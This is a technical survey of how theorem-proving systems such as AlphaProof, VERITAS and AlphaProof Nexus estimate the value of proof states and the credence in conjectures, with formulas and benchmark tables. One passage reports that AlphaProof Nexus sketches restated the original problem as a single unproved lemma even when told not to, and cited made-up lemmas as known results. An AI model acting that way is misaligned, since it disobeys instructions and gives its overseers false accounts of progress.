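Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, trained an early critic for GPT-f, an OpenAI prover that works in Metamath, a proof language with much smaller steps than Lean's. They ran many searches and labeled each goal P if the search had proved it and N if it had not. They trained the model to predict the label and used the probability it gave to P as the critic's output. If a tactic created several subgoals, they multiplied the subgoals' probabilities.

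This number is a forecast of success on a subgoal. A goal labeled N isn't necessarily false or unprovable. Each search expanded at most 128 goals, so an easy goal could get an N because the search never returned to it. A different prover, or the same one with a larger budget, would have produced different labels.

Two years later, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, replaced the two labels with eleven classes of proof size. Class 10 held the shortest proofs, class 1 held proofs of more than 20 tactics, and class 0 held goals the search had not proved, whose proofs they treated as infinitely long. The value was the average class, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities and scaled to run from 0 to 1.

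That average can be low because the proof is long or because there may be no proof. A goal that certainly has a proof of about a dozen steps falls in class 5 and has a value of 0.5, as does a goal with an even chance of having a one-step proof or no proof. The training data came only from searches that had proved their main statement, although these included subgoals that remained unproved. In a direct comparison on a set of library theorems, the prover solved 56.3% using the size classes and 55.6% using the two labels.

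Lample and colleagues at Meta trained a critic that computes the probability of the word "PROVABLE" against "UNPROVABLE". Despite these labels, it too estimates whether the prover will find a proof. The training target was 1 for a goal the search had proved and 0 for a goal where every tactic had failed. For other goals that the search had visited often enough, the target was the search's final estimate.

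Multiplying the estimates for subgoals treats their outcomes as independent. For example, two subgoals with estimates of 0.8 and 0.5 get a combined estimate of 0.4. But subgoals of the same theorem often need similar ideas, so a prover that can solve one is more likely to solve the other, and the combined estimate may be too low.

*HunyuanProver* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a success critic and a distance critic for a Lean prover at Tencent. The success critic learned from states labeled +1 if they led to a proof and −1 if they did not. Training minimized squared error, so if a share q of similar states led to a proof, the best prediction is 2q − 1. An output of 0.4 therefore corresponds to a 70% chance of success.

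The distance critic predicts how many proof steps remain, up to 64, by repeatedly halving a range. With a maximum of 8, for example, it would predict 6 by choosing 5–8, then 5–6, then 6. The prover compares two states by their broad ranges first, so an error in the last choice has little effect.

### What AlphaProof counts

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proof search as a game with a reward of −1 for every tactic. The return from a state is the sum of rewards until the proof is complete, so a proof with five tactics in a row has a return of −5.

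When a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals, the return is the lowest return among them, not their sum:

return of a split state = min(return of subgoal 1, …, return of subgoal k)

The value of a state is therefore minus the number of tactics in the longest branch of the proof. It measures the depth of the proof, not the total work, so a state with one ten-step subgoal has the same value as a state with six ten-step subgoals.

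Hubert and colleagues chose the minimum because it encourages the prover to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. Suppose one tactic leaves subgoals that need 9 steps and 1 step, and another leaves subgoals that need 5 and 6. Counting the split itself as a step, the first proof takes 11 steps and the second takes 12, so a sum would favor the first. The longest branch is 10 steps in the first proof and 7 in the second, so the minimum favors the second.

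AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters and takes the proof state as input. Its policy suggests tactics, and its value head estimates the return by assigning a probability to each of 64 ranges of values. These are probabilities for different proof lengths, not for the statement being true or false.

### How AlphaProof chooses what to try

Each round of the search, called a simulation, starts at the original statement and follows existing tactics down the tree to an unexpanded state. The policy proposes six tactics there, and Lean discards any that are invalid. The value head estimates the new state's value, and the search uses this to update its estimates for the states above.

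On the way down, the search picks the tactic a in state s with the highest score:

score = Q(s,a) + c(s) × π(a|s)^(1/τ) × √N(s) / (N(s,a) + 1)

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability for the tactic, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all tactics in that state. The second term is a bonus for tactics the search has rarely tried. The settings c and τ control the size of the bonus and how much it depends on the policy.

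The first term, Q, converts the estimated steps into a number between 0 and 1:

Q(s,a) = γ^(−V(s,a) − 1)

V(s,a) is the negative of the estimated number of steps left, including tactic a, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If a tactic finishes the proof, V = −1 and Q = γ⁰ = 1. If V = −5 and γ = 0.9, then Q = 0.9⁴, or about 0.656.

Suppose a prover has two tactics to choose from at the start, with γ = 0.9:

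| Tactic | Estimated steps left after it | V | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One goal: 4 | −5 | 0.656 |
| B | Two subgoals: 2 and 7 | −8 | 0.478 |

Tactic B's value depends only on the seven-step subgoal. Without the bonus, the search would keep trying A. If it has tried A 95 times and B 5 times, and c(s) × π(a|s)^(1/τ) is 0.2 for both, the bonus is 0.2 × 10/96, or 0.021, for A and 0.2 × 10/6, or 0.333, for B. The scores are then 0.677 and 0.812, so the search tries B next. It would also switch to B if A turned out to be harder than estimated. For example, if V for A fell to −10, A's Q would fall to 0.387, below B's.

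After choosing B, the search chooses which subgoal to work on. It replaces Q with 1 − Q, which gives 0.1 for the two-step subgoal and 0.469 for the seven-step one, so apart from the bonus, it works on the harder subgoal first. This makes sense because B is useless unless the prover can prove both subgoals, and failing on the harder one would waste any work on the easier one.

AlphaProof uses a γ of 0.99, according to the settings that Hubert and colleagues published with their paper. With this value, Q is 0.961 for 5 steps, 0.932 for 8 and 0.611 for 50. Q would be the probability of completing every step before the last if each had an independent 99% chance of success. But Hubert and colleagues set γ by hand to control the search, and did not derive it from how often steps succeed.

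### Learning from settled statements

The network first learned from general text and code, then from about 300,000 steps in human proofs from Mathlib. These proofs gave the value head its first examples of how many steps remain at each point.

AlphaProof trained mostly on statements that it tried to prove or disprove itself. Another language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. On a test of 50 IMO problems, its translations were right 60% of the time. Mistranslations do less harm here than they would to someone studying a particular conjecture, because a mistranslated statement is still precise and the network can learn from a proof or disproof of it.

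For each attempt, the training system chose with equal probability whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove the statement. To disprove a statement, AlphaProof searches for a proof of its negation. The budget for an attempt started at 250 simulations and grew by 17% for each recent failure on the same statement, up to 16,000. The system mostly chose new statements and ones that AlphaProof had solved on some attempts but not others. It rarely chose statements that AlphaProof had mastered, and never chose ones that AlphaProof had disproved.

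When an attempt succeeded, the states and tactics in the proof became training data. The policy learned to predict the tactics, and the value head learned to predict the return from each state. Hubert and colleagues discarded failed attempts, so these had no direct effect on the network.

### Steps given success

Because of that choice, the value head learns to answer a conditional question: if AlphaProof proves this goal, how long will the longest branch of the proof be? If T is that length, the value approximates

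V(s) ≈ −(average of T over goals like s that AlphaProof proved)

This formula does not include the probability that AlphaProof will prove the goal. Suppose AlphaProof attempts 100 goals of one kind and proves them all in 5 steps. It also attempts 100 of another kind, proves 2 of them in 5 steps and fails on 98. The training target is −5 for both kinds. With GPT-f's labels, the targets would average 1 for the first kind and 0.02 for the second.

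Neither a success forecast nor AlphaProof's value shows how many of the 98 unproved goals are true. They could all be false, or all be true but too hard for the prover. AlphaProof's value also does not reflect that the attempts failed.

For a false statement, the number of steps to a proof is infinite, but the value head still gives a finite estimate. It has to extrapolate from provable goals that look similar, and Hubert and colleagues don't report how it behaves on false statements. The value head may give these worse values on average, for example if they tend to resemble goals with long proofs, but nothing in the training requires this.

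One could also run the value head on both a conjecture and its negation. An estimate of 10 steps for the conjecture and 40 for the negation might be weak evidence that the conjecture is true. But at most one of the two has a proof, assuming the axioms are consistent, so at least one of the estimates is for a proof that doesn't exist. The two estimates also have no required relationship, whereas credences in a statement and its negation must add up to 1. To turn the estimates into a credence, one would need to test them on many statements already known to be true or false.

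Even for true statements, the estimates may be too low. Suppose half the goals of some kind have 5-step proofs and half have 40-step proofs, so the average is 22.5 steps. If AlphaProof proves all the short ones but only a tenth of the long ones, the proofs it finds average (0.5 × 5 + 0.05 × 40)/0.55, or about 8 steps.

AlphaProof's estimates of how many steps a proof needs are especially unreliable for open conjectures. It trained mainly on competition-style problems that it could settle with at most 16,000 simulations. Its own attempts gave it no examples of proofs too long to find within that budget, so a low step count for a famous conjecture would be very weak evidence about the length of its proof.

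A problem can be hard even when the distance to a proof is short. AlphaProof's proof of an inequality from the 2020 IMO has only two main tactics. The first applies a known inequality between averages, and the second calls a powerful automatic procedure with a carefully chosen list of expressions. A perfect value estimate at the start would be −2, but finding those two tactics could still take a very long search.

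The value can guide a search without being a probability, partly because the search corrects some of the value head's errors. Suppose the value head estimates 5 remaining steps for every state along a route that can't lead to a proof. After the search has gone 10 steps down, the estimate for the whole route is 15 steps, and after 20 it is 25. The route's score falls even though the value head still estimates that a proof is 5 steps away.

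### How much the value estimate contributes

AlphaProof became much more efficient during its main training, which used about 80,000 days of computing on Google's TPU chips. By the end, it could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more simulations.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the value estimate. The policy and the value head learned from the same proofs at the same time, and a better policy alone would reduce the number of simulations. Hubert and colleagues do not report a test of the trained system without the value estimate.

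Under the published settings, both the policy and the value estimates seem to matter. With τ = 200, the policy's probabilities barely affect the bonus. A tactic with probability 0.5 gets a weight only 2% higher than one with probability 0.01. The search therefore chooses among existing tactics almost entirely by their values and how often it has tried them. But the policy determines which tactics are available, and by the formula for adding more, a state gets a second set of six only after about 2,150 visits.

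More computing time also helped. On 258 past IMO problems, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of TPU time per problem and 43.7% with 12 hours. For the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues trained it further on variants of the target problem, which raised the rate to 58.3%. These gains show that search and extra training help AlphaProof solve more problems, but they don't show that it accurately estimates how many steps remain in a proof.

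Experiments on the earlier provers give better evidence about the contribution of a trained critic. In each row of the table, the two versions differ mainly in whether they use one:

| Prover | Test | Solved without trained critic | Solved with trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f | Metamath theorems | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| HyperTree Proof Search | Metamath theorems | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| HyperTree Proof Search | Mathematical identities | 65.6% | 78.1% |
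| HunyuanProver, distance critic | Competition problems in Lean | 64.8% | 68.4% |

The critics helped in every case, usually by 4 or 5 percentage points. HunyuanProver's gain was 9 of 244 problems. How researchers label unproved goals can matter as much as having a critic. When Lample and colleagues gave every unproved goal a target of 0, the success rate on identities fell to 63.1%, slightly below the rate with no critic. Many of those goals probably had proofs that the search had not found.

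None of these experiments measured calibration, and a critic needs only ranking ability to guide a search.

### Provers since AlphaProof

Harmonic's prover, which produced machine-checked solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, also learns from failures. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the training data for the prover's value estimate include states from successful proofs, and nearby states that the system had disproved or had failed to prove after significant effort. A low value can therefore be a sign that the prover is unlikely to prove a goal, which AlphaProof is not directly trained to recognize. But a low value does not distinguish a false goal from one that is true but too hard.

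Like AlphaProof, Aristotle works on the most difficult subgoal first. It also adds the negation of each goal to the search tree, so it can divide its effort between proving the goal and refuting it. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof also refuted wrong candidate answers before attempting full proofs.

Some provers write a whole proof at once and then repair it using Lean's error messages. Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, trained a critic to choose which failed proof to repair next, or whether to start again. The critic learned from pairs in which later attempts on a path that ended in a proof ranked above earlier ones, and starting again ranked above attempts that had never been successfully repaired.

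Only the differences between the resulting scores affect the choice, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The scores are therefore neither probabilities nor step counts. With 256 attempts per problem, the larger of the two provers solved 110 of 660 Putnam problems using the critic and 104 choosing at random. The same base model without repairs solved 41, so most of the improvement came from learning to repair proofs.

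*LeanProgress* (2025) describes a tool that shows people writing Lean proofs how many steps probably remain, alongside suggested tactics. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimated remaining cost in dollars to guide a search. A false goal has an infinite cost in the paper's theory, but in practice it starts with a finite estimate, because a general language model makes the first estimate by choosing one of seven ranges between about 2 and 51 cents. The search raises the estimate after each failed attempt.

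Other recent work does not use a trained critic. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained provers using feedback from Lean. The model attempts several proofs of each statement, and the training compares each result with the average for the group. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, which is a rough estimate of the model's chance of proving that statement.

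For failed proofs, Kim and Yun also treat the tactics before the first error differently from those after it. Lean can confirm that a tactic is valid, but a valid tactic may not bring the proof any closer to completion. With 64 attempts per problem, the method raised one prover's success rate on competition problems from 56.7% to 59.2%.

The simplest successful design has no search tree. In Moalla, Rammal and colleagues' *h1* (2026), a general language model edits a Lean file, reads the errors, summarizes what it has learned and repeats these steps until a checker accepts the proof or the budget runs out. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of 672 Putnam problems. AlphaProof solved 50 of 100 formalized research conjectures with known solutions, and h1 matched this with the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash, at an estimated cost of less than 30 cents per problem.

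The comparison with h1 shows that a prover can now reach a high level without a trained value estimate, but the language models in h1 are newer than AlphaProof, so it does not show that such estimates are useless. Moalla and colleagues report that some successful attempts took up to 95 hours of work, and the design did not require the system to estimate how far it was from a proof.

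## Language models that judge which statements and proof attempts deserve effort

The critics in the previous section were trained on large numbers of earlier proof searches. Many newer provers skip that training and instead prompt a general language model with a statement, a proposed lemma or an unfinished proof. The model returns a verdict, a probability or a ranking.

The prompt determines what the model's reply estimates. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a prover for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, that prompts its model to judge whether the remaining goals are provable or contain a contradiction. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) abandons lemmas that the prover itself judges unprovable, so a wrong verdict can make it discard a lemma it needs. In *Maestro* (2026), a model reviews each plan before other models work on its lemmas, checking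 that the lemmas match the definitions and divide the difficulty instead of moving it elsewhere.

### Forecasts from a prompted critic

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports probabilities given by a language model and how accurate they were. The 
prover it describes, also called VERITAS, uses one inexpensive general model, either Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, for all its language-model roles. The model first writes five complete proofs of a statement. If Lean rejects all five, VERITAS keeps the steps before each error and searches for ways to continue from them.

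For example, one problem is to show that if n is greater than 10 and is both a square and a cube, then n is at least 64. In five attempts, Haiku assumed that n = x² = t³ is below 64 and tried to show that x < 8 and t < 4, which would leave only a few cases to check. All five failed at t < 4 because Lean's automatic arithmetic could not prove it. VERITAS kept the steps up to x < 8, and in the next round Haiku proved t < 4 by a different argument.

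Before the search, the critic reads the statement, the failed proofs and Lean's error messages, and estimates the probability that the search will succeed. If this success forecast is below 0.1, VERITAS runs two rounds of search instead of ten, with six new attempts in each round. During the search, the critic estimates the probability that a few more steps will complete each new partial proof. VERITAS drops partial proofs rated below 0.05 and uses the other ratings as value estimates.

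With the second prompt, the critic also judges whether the statement is false as written in Lean. A misformalization can make a true statement false. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The critic labeled 9 statements false with Haiku and 12 with Luna. VERITAS then proved one of them, so at least one verdict was wrong.

Acharya and colleagues tested VERITAS on 244 competition problems. The table covers the statements that were still unproved when the search began:

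| Success forecast | Haiku 5.5: statements | Proved | GPT-6 Luna: statements | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 23 | 2 (9%) | 29 | 1 (3%) |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 11 | 5 (45%) | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 11 | 9 (82%) | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| 0.6 and above | 13 | 11 (85%) | 18 | 14 (78%) |

The forecasts separate hopeless statements from promising ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.86 for both models when forecasts in the same band count as ties. However, the forecasts in the two middle bands were too low. VERITAS proved about half the statements with forecasts between 0.1 and 0.3, and four fifths of those between 0.3 and 0.6. The critic had just seen five failures on each problem and may have given them too much weight, since competition problems are known to be solvable, apart from a few that someone formalized wrongly. By contrast, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its chances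 on open conjectures.

### Did the low forecasts cause the failures?

Statements with forecasts below 0.1 received only a fifth of the usual search, so the low forecasts may have partly caused the failures they predicted. Acharya and colleagues checked this with two other provers that ran the same models at full budget on every statement. One proved two of the 23 statements Haiku had rated low and none of Luna's 29. The other proved none of Haiku's and one of Luna's.

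This suggests that most of the low-rated statements really were hard for these models. But both other provers solved fewer problems than VERITAS overall, so a full VERITAS search might have found proofs they missed.

Removing the critic from VERITAS is a more direct test. Without the critic, the search proved one more statement with Haiku and five more with Luna. If all five of Luna's extra proofs were for statements in the lowest-rated band, the success rate in that band would rise from 1 in 29 to 6 in 29, and the AUROC would fall from 0.86 to about 0.78. The forecasts would still be informative, but less so than the table indicates.

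The critic reduced the cost of the search from $1.08 to $0.77 with Haiku (29%) and from $1.72 to $1.36 with Luna (21%). The one proof lost with Haiku is within the variation between repeated runs of the full system, which differed by up to two proofs. With Luna, the critic lost five proofs and saved 36 cents, or about 7 cents per lost proof. Most users would pay 7 cents for another proof, so this kind of saving matters mainly when each attempt is expensive.

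Other provers also use estimates to control spending. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the chance that another attempt will succeed and what it will cost, then either continues or starts again with a new set of lemmas. On a selection of Putnam problems, this cut costs by an average of 28.9% compared with a fixed number of steps, with no loss in performance. LEVER, which estimates remaining costs in dollars, cost 34% less than a strong agent working in a single conversation. Jain and colleagues report that LEVER solved 96% of its Putnam problems, while the agent solved 80%.

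### A critic with and without feedback from Lean

VERITAS combines its critic with a great deal of information from Lean. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) tested a search that relies on the critic alone. The prover proposes subgoals in ordinary language, and a critic scores each one from 0 to 100, averaged over five answers. The prover then writes complete proofs based on each subgoal. In the full version, the share of these proofs that Lean accepts also counts towards the subgoal's value.

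The critics here are specialized proving models that Bodla and Yang prompted to give scores but did not train as critics. The table shows the share of competition problems solved:

| Prover | Attempts per problem | No search | Critic alone | Critic and Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 32 | 75.2% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 64 | 76.3% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 32 | 82.4% | 81.6% | 84.2% |
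| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 64 | 83.3% | 82.5% | 85.6% |

With the critic alone, the search did slightly worse than writing the same number of independent proofs. Adding Lean's results made it better than independent proofs in every case. Bodla and Yang did not test a search guided by Lean alone, so we can't tell how much the critic contributes to the full version. But the choice of critic matters. When Goedel-Prover wrote the proofs, using DeepSeek-Prover as the critic raised the success rate from 84.2% to 86.1%, and using a third model, Kimina-Prover, lowered it to 82.7%.

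### Ranking proof sketches in AlphaProof Nexus

A model may be able to pick the better of two unfinished proofs even if it can't assign a sensible probability to either. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system for open problems, uses such comparisons. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*.

The system works with proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but leave some goals unproved. Language models revise the sketches, and AlphaProof tries to fill the gaps. Lean can confirm that a sketch is valid so far, but it cannot measure how good an incomplete sketch is. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks sketches in groups of seven, based on how clear the strategy is, how plausible the remaining goals are and how novel the approach is.

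To combine the rankings, Tsoukalas and colleagues give each sketch s a strength λₛ. In their model, the chance that a sketch comes first in its group is

λₛ / (sum of the strengths in the group)

and the same rule then applies to second place among the remaining sketches, and so on. The system estimates the strengths that best explain all the rankings so far, starting from a mild assumption about their typical size. It then converts each strength to an Elo score, a scale that chess players use for ratings:

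Elo = 1200 + 400 × log₁₀ λₛ

A sketch with 400 points more than another has ten times its strength, so the model predicts that the rater will prefer it 10 times out of 11, or about 91% of the time. This probability describes only the rater's preferences, and either sketch could still have almost no chance of becoming a proof.

To choose which sketch to revise next, the system takes the 64 highest-scoring sketches, rescales their scores to run from 0 to 1, and adds a bonus for sketches it has rarely chosen. Because the system is choosing among sketches it already has, the scores only have to indicate which one is most promising.

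Suppose three sketches of an easy theorem have chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of leading to a proof, and three sketches of a very hard one have chances of 0.009, 0.006 and 0.003. A good rater would rank both sets in the same order, and since the scores depend only on rank, both sets would get the same scores. The scores would guide the search equally well for each theorem but would not show which theorem deserved more effort. Even if a statement is false, one of its sketches will have the highest score.

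Outside mathematics, *RankJudge* (2026) tested how well language models judge conversations. The models compared two conversations directly and also scored each one separately. The two methods ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.81, but a model that is good at comparisons is not always equally good at giving absolute scores.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined the highest-scoring sketches for a sample of problems the system had failed to solve. Many put the main difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the original problem in slightly different words. The model did this even when told not to. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the model had made up but described as known results. The rater had given high scores to sketches that were no closer to a proof, much as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra treated plausible reductions as near-certain successes.

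A basic version without raters or AlphaProof also solved all nine of the Erdős problems that the full system solved. The full system cost between a fifth and a half as much on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on most of the others. The comparison favors the full system, because Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the nine problems from its successes. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the raters, because the full system includes AlphaProof too.

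### Training on a critic's predictions

A critic can also guide the training of a model. A common training method called GRPO, like the one Kim and Yun used, subtracts the average score for a group of answers from the score of each complete answer. Every token in an answer gets this difference as its credit, so a small slip at the end of a long proof also lowers the credit for the good reasoning before it.

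*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) replaces many of the final scores with predictions. Its method, AC2, takes the beginning of an earlier attempt and has the model write 16 continuations, each up to 10,000 tokens long. A full attempt can take 50,000 tokens, so stopping early greatly reduces computation. A critic predicts the final score each continuation will lead to, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the continuation's credit is that prediction minus the average of all the predictions. If there were only four continuations, with predictions of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, the average would be 0.5 and the credits would be 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1.

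The critic is the same model with a different prompt, but unlike the critic in VERITAS, it learns from results, as training moves its predictions towards the average score of the continuations. When the model has already solved a problem, the critic is also given that solution, which makes its predictions more accurate. Another language model grades the proofs, which are in ordinary language, so the critic predicts a grade rather than whether Lean would accept a proof.

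AC2 uses the critic's predictions for a problem only under three conditions:

- The critic's average error over the last five training steps is below a set limit.
- Its most recent error on that particular problem is below a stricter limit.
- The model has solved the problem at least once.

To check that the critic remains accurate, AC2 still completes the attempts for a quarter of the problems that pass. An open conjecture would fail the third condition until the model had solved it, so this test can show that a critic is reliable on familiar problems but can't validate a forecast for an unsolved one.

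Wen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, and tested it on 60 olympiad problems. Its best average score was 20.6%, compared with 18.5% for GRPO, and it passed GRPO's best score with about 40% as much computation for generating text. When Wen and colleagues dropped the condition on individual problems and relied on the critic for every problem, the score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% over ten training steps. A run that kept the condition had reached 15.3% by then, although only 18% of its problems met it.

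Even on problems that qualified, the critic's direct predictions were fairly rough. Partway through training, its prediction for an unfinished attempt differed from the average final score by 0.211 on average. Wen and colleagues reduced this error to 0.065 by letting the model continue the attempt 16 times and averaging the critic's predictions for the continuations, using real scores for any that had finished.

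The credits for single continuations were less accurate, with a correlation of only 0.39 with credits from the final scores. The final scores are themselves noisy, since the same beginning can lead to a good or a bad proof by chance. The predictions were still good enough for training, which averages over many continuations.

### How errors in the estimates reduce the chance of a proof

*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) studies how a critic's errors affect a prover's success rate. It defines statistical provability as the probability that a given prover finds a proof within a given number of calls to a verifier such as Lean. This probability is an average over a stream of problems, so a value of 40% does not mean that each problem has a 40% chance of being proved.

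The best possible prover would solve every problem that has a proof within the budget. Sonoda and colleagues compare it with a prover that estimates the chance of success after each possible step and always takes the step with the highest estimate. If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, then

best possible success rate − prover's success rate ≤ 2 × ε × L

where L is the average number of calls the prover makes before it finds a proof or runs out of budget.

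The factor 2ε is the most that the prover can lose at a single step. Suppose the best step has a true value of 0.80 and ε is 0.05, so its estimate is at least 0.75. If the prover chooses another step, that step's estimate must also be at least 0.75, so its true value is at least 0.70 and the loss is at most 0.10. Adding the maximum losses over all the steps gives the formula.

Long proofs therefore require very accurate estimates. With L = 20 and ε = 0.01, the prover could lose up to 40 percentage points. With ε = 0.025, the limit is 100 points, which is uninformative because no loss can be larger. An error of 0.065, like the better average in the study by Wen and colleagues, would make the formula uninformative for a proof of eight steps. The formula also uses the largest error, which is usually well above the average.

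According to the theory, the part of the error that comes from limited data shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of training labels and d is the number of independent ways in which the relevant proof states vary. With d = 8, halving this part of the error takes about 1,000 times as many labels. Lemmas that shorten proofs reduce L directly, which may take less effort than collecting more labels.

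These results depend on strong assumptions:

- The training data cover all the kinds of proof states that the prover will meet.
- The steps the prover considers always include a best one.
- Proof states that look similar to the critic have similar chances of success.
- The training labels show whether the best possible prover would succeed from each state. Real labels come from imperfect provers, which fail on many provable goals.
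- The prover always follows its highest estimate and never goes back to try another route.

The last assumption excludes most of the provers described above, including VERITAS and AlphaProof Nexus, which can return to earlier attempts. The first two exclude conjectures whose proofs need an idea missing from the training data or one the prover would never propose. Sonoda and colleagues also point out that the guarantee no longer holds if a new prover reaches states that the data don't cover.

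The theory's target also differs from a reasonable credence. Lean always gives the same response to the same step, so the best possible prover either can or can't finish the proof from a given state within the budget. The true value of a step is therefore always 1 or 0, just as a coherent reasoner gives every theorem a probability of 1. A critic that gives 0.5 to a state it can't judge has an error of 0.5, even if half of all such states are provable.

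This also means that the formula is a poor guide to the actual loss. If every error were below 0.5, each step that kept a proof within reach would have an estimate above 0.5, and every other step would have an estimate below 0.5. The prover would then always choose correctly and lose nothing, however long the proof. If some errors are 0.5 or more, the formula's limit on the loss is at least 100 points for a proof of any length.

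## What attempts at proof and disproof say about a conjecture

Provers such as AlphaProof try to refute a conjecture by searching for a proof of its negation. The negation of Goldbach's conjecture is that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, so finding one such number would prove the negation. Negating a goal that has assumptions takes more care. Suppose the assumption is n > 3 and the goal is n² > 20. The full claim is that every n above 3 has n² > 20, so the negation is that some n above 3 has n² ≤ 20, which is true for n = 4. Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaProof a command that moves all the assumptions into the statement before negating it. In AlphaProof Nexus, the Lean file has a blank for "true" or "false", and the model must fill it in and prove its answer.

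If Lean accepts a proof of the formal statement or of its negation, the statement is settled, and a credence in it should go to 1 or 0 respectively. If both searches fail, the statement is still open, so the failures can shift the credence but not take it to 1 or 0. More computing time might settle the statement, but *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search for a proof that doesn't exist may never end.

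### How a double failure changes a credence

Let p be the credence before the attempts. Let a be the chance that the prover finds a proof if the statement is true, and b the chance that it finds a disproof if the statement is false. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Statement true | Statement false |
|---|---|---|
| Prover settles it | p × a | (1 − p) × b |
| Both searches fail | p(1 − a) | (1 − p)(1 − b) |

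After a double failure, only the bottom row is possible. The new credence is the part of that row's probability that belongs to a true statement:

new credence = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b))

Suppose a conjecture has credence p = 0.6, and a prover has probability a = 0.4 of proving it if it is true and b = 0.5 of refuting it if it is false. If the prover does neither, the new credence is p(1 − a)/[p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)] = 0.36/(0.36 + 0.20), or about 0.64. If b is 0.7 instead, the new credence is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The credence rises in both cases because the prover was more likely to refute a false statement than to prove a true one. It would fall if a were larger than b, and stay at 0.6 if they were equal.

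Before the attempts, the prover's owner should expect no change in their credence on average. With b = 0.5, there is a 24% chance of a proof, a 20% chance of a disproof and a 56% chance that both attempts fail. The average credence afterwards is 0.24 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.56 × 0.643, which is 0.6 again.

The result also depends on what the prover searched for. If it looked only for a proof, b is 0 and a failure lowers the credence from 0.6 to 0.47. If it looked only for a disproof, with b = 0.5, a failure raises the credence to 0.75. A report that a prover "failed on" a conjecture is hard to use unless the reader knows whether the prover was looking for a proof, a disproof or both.

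### Why the two chances are hard to know

One could try to measure a on statements already known to be true. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public collection of Lean statements maintained by Google DeepMind. The collection includes a fixed test set of 100 statements that are not open problems. Half are research results with known proofs, and the rest are textbook facts and simple checks of definitions. AlphaProof proved 48.7% of the test set with 16,000 simulations per statement, and a development version of AlphaProof Nexus proved 66%.

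These rates don't carry over to open conjectures. In first runs with modest budgets, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus both resolved none of a second fixed set of 100 open statements. Someone who took a = 0.66 from the first set would have treated those failures as much stronger evidence than they were. People have usually already tried the easier arguments on an open statement, so even if it is true, it is harder to prove than a typical theorem.

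There is no equally natural way to measure b. Measuring it would require false statements that resemble open conjectures, but the false statements researchers make by altering theorems may be much easier to refute than open conjectures that are false.

The two chances can also differ because some correct arguments are harder to write in Lean than others. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalize it, often because it uses standard results that Mathlib lacks. A proof of a general theorem may need many such results, whereas a numerical counterexample may need only a long calculation. This would make b larger than a for some kinds of conjecture, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

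Failures also often go unreported. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a lecture in which Tao said of AI results in mathematics, "Successes are announced and failures are not." If nobody has announced a result on a conjecture, an outsider can't tell whether provers have failed on it many times or never tried it.

### Conjectures about integer sequences

Benchmarks that test systems on every problem in a fixed list avoid this reporting problem. One is OEIS Open, the test of 492 conjectures that Adamczewski published at the research group Epoch AI in August 2026. The AlphaProof Nexus team had started with 2,649 open conjectures in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). It had Gemini choose 500 that looked interesting, suitable for a prover and not famous, and a Gemini-based system translated them into Lean. Eight of the 500 were excluded for technical reasons.

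Most of the conjectures have probably received little attention. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no references or links. The models worked in a simple loop with Lean, Python and a computer algebra system, and could submit a proof of either each conjecture or its negation.

| Model | Conjectures | Budget for each | Resolved |
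|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | $50 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 492 | $50 | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | random 100 | $200 | 44% |
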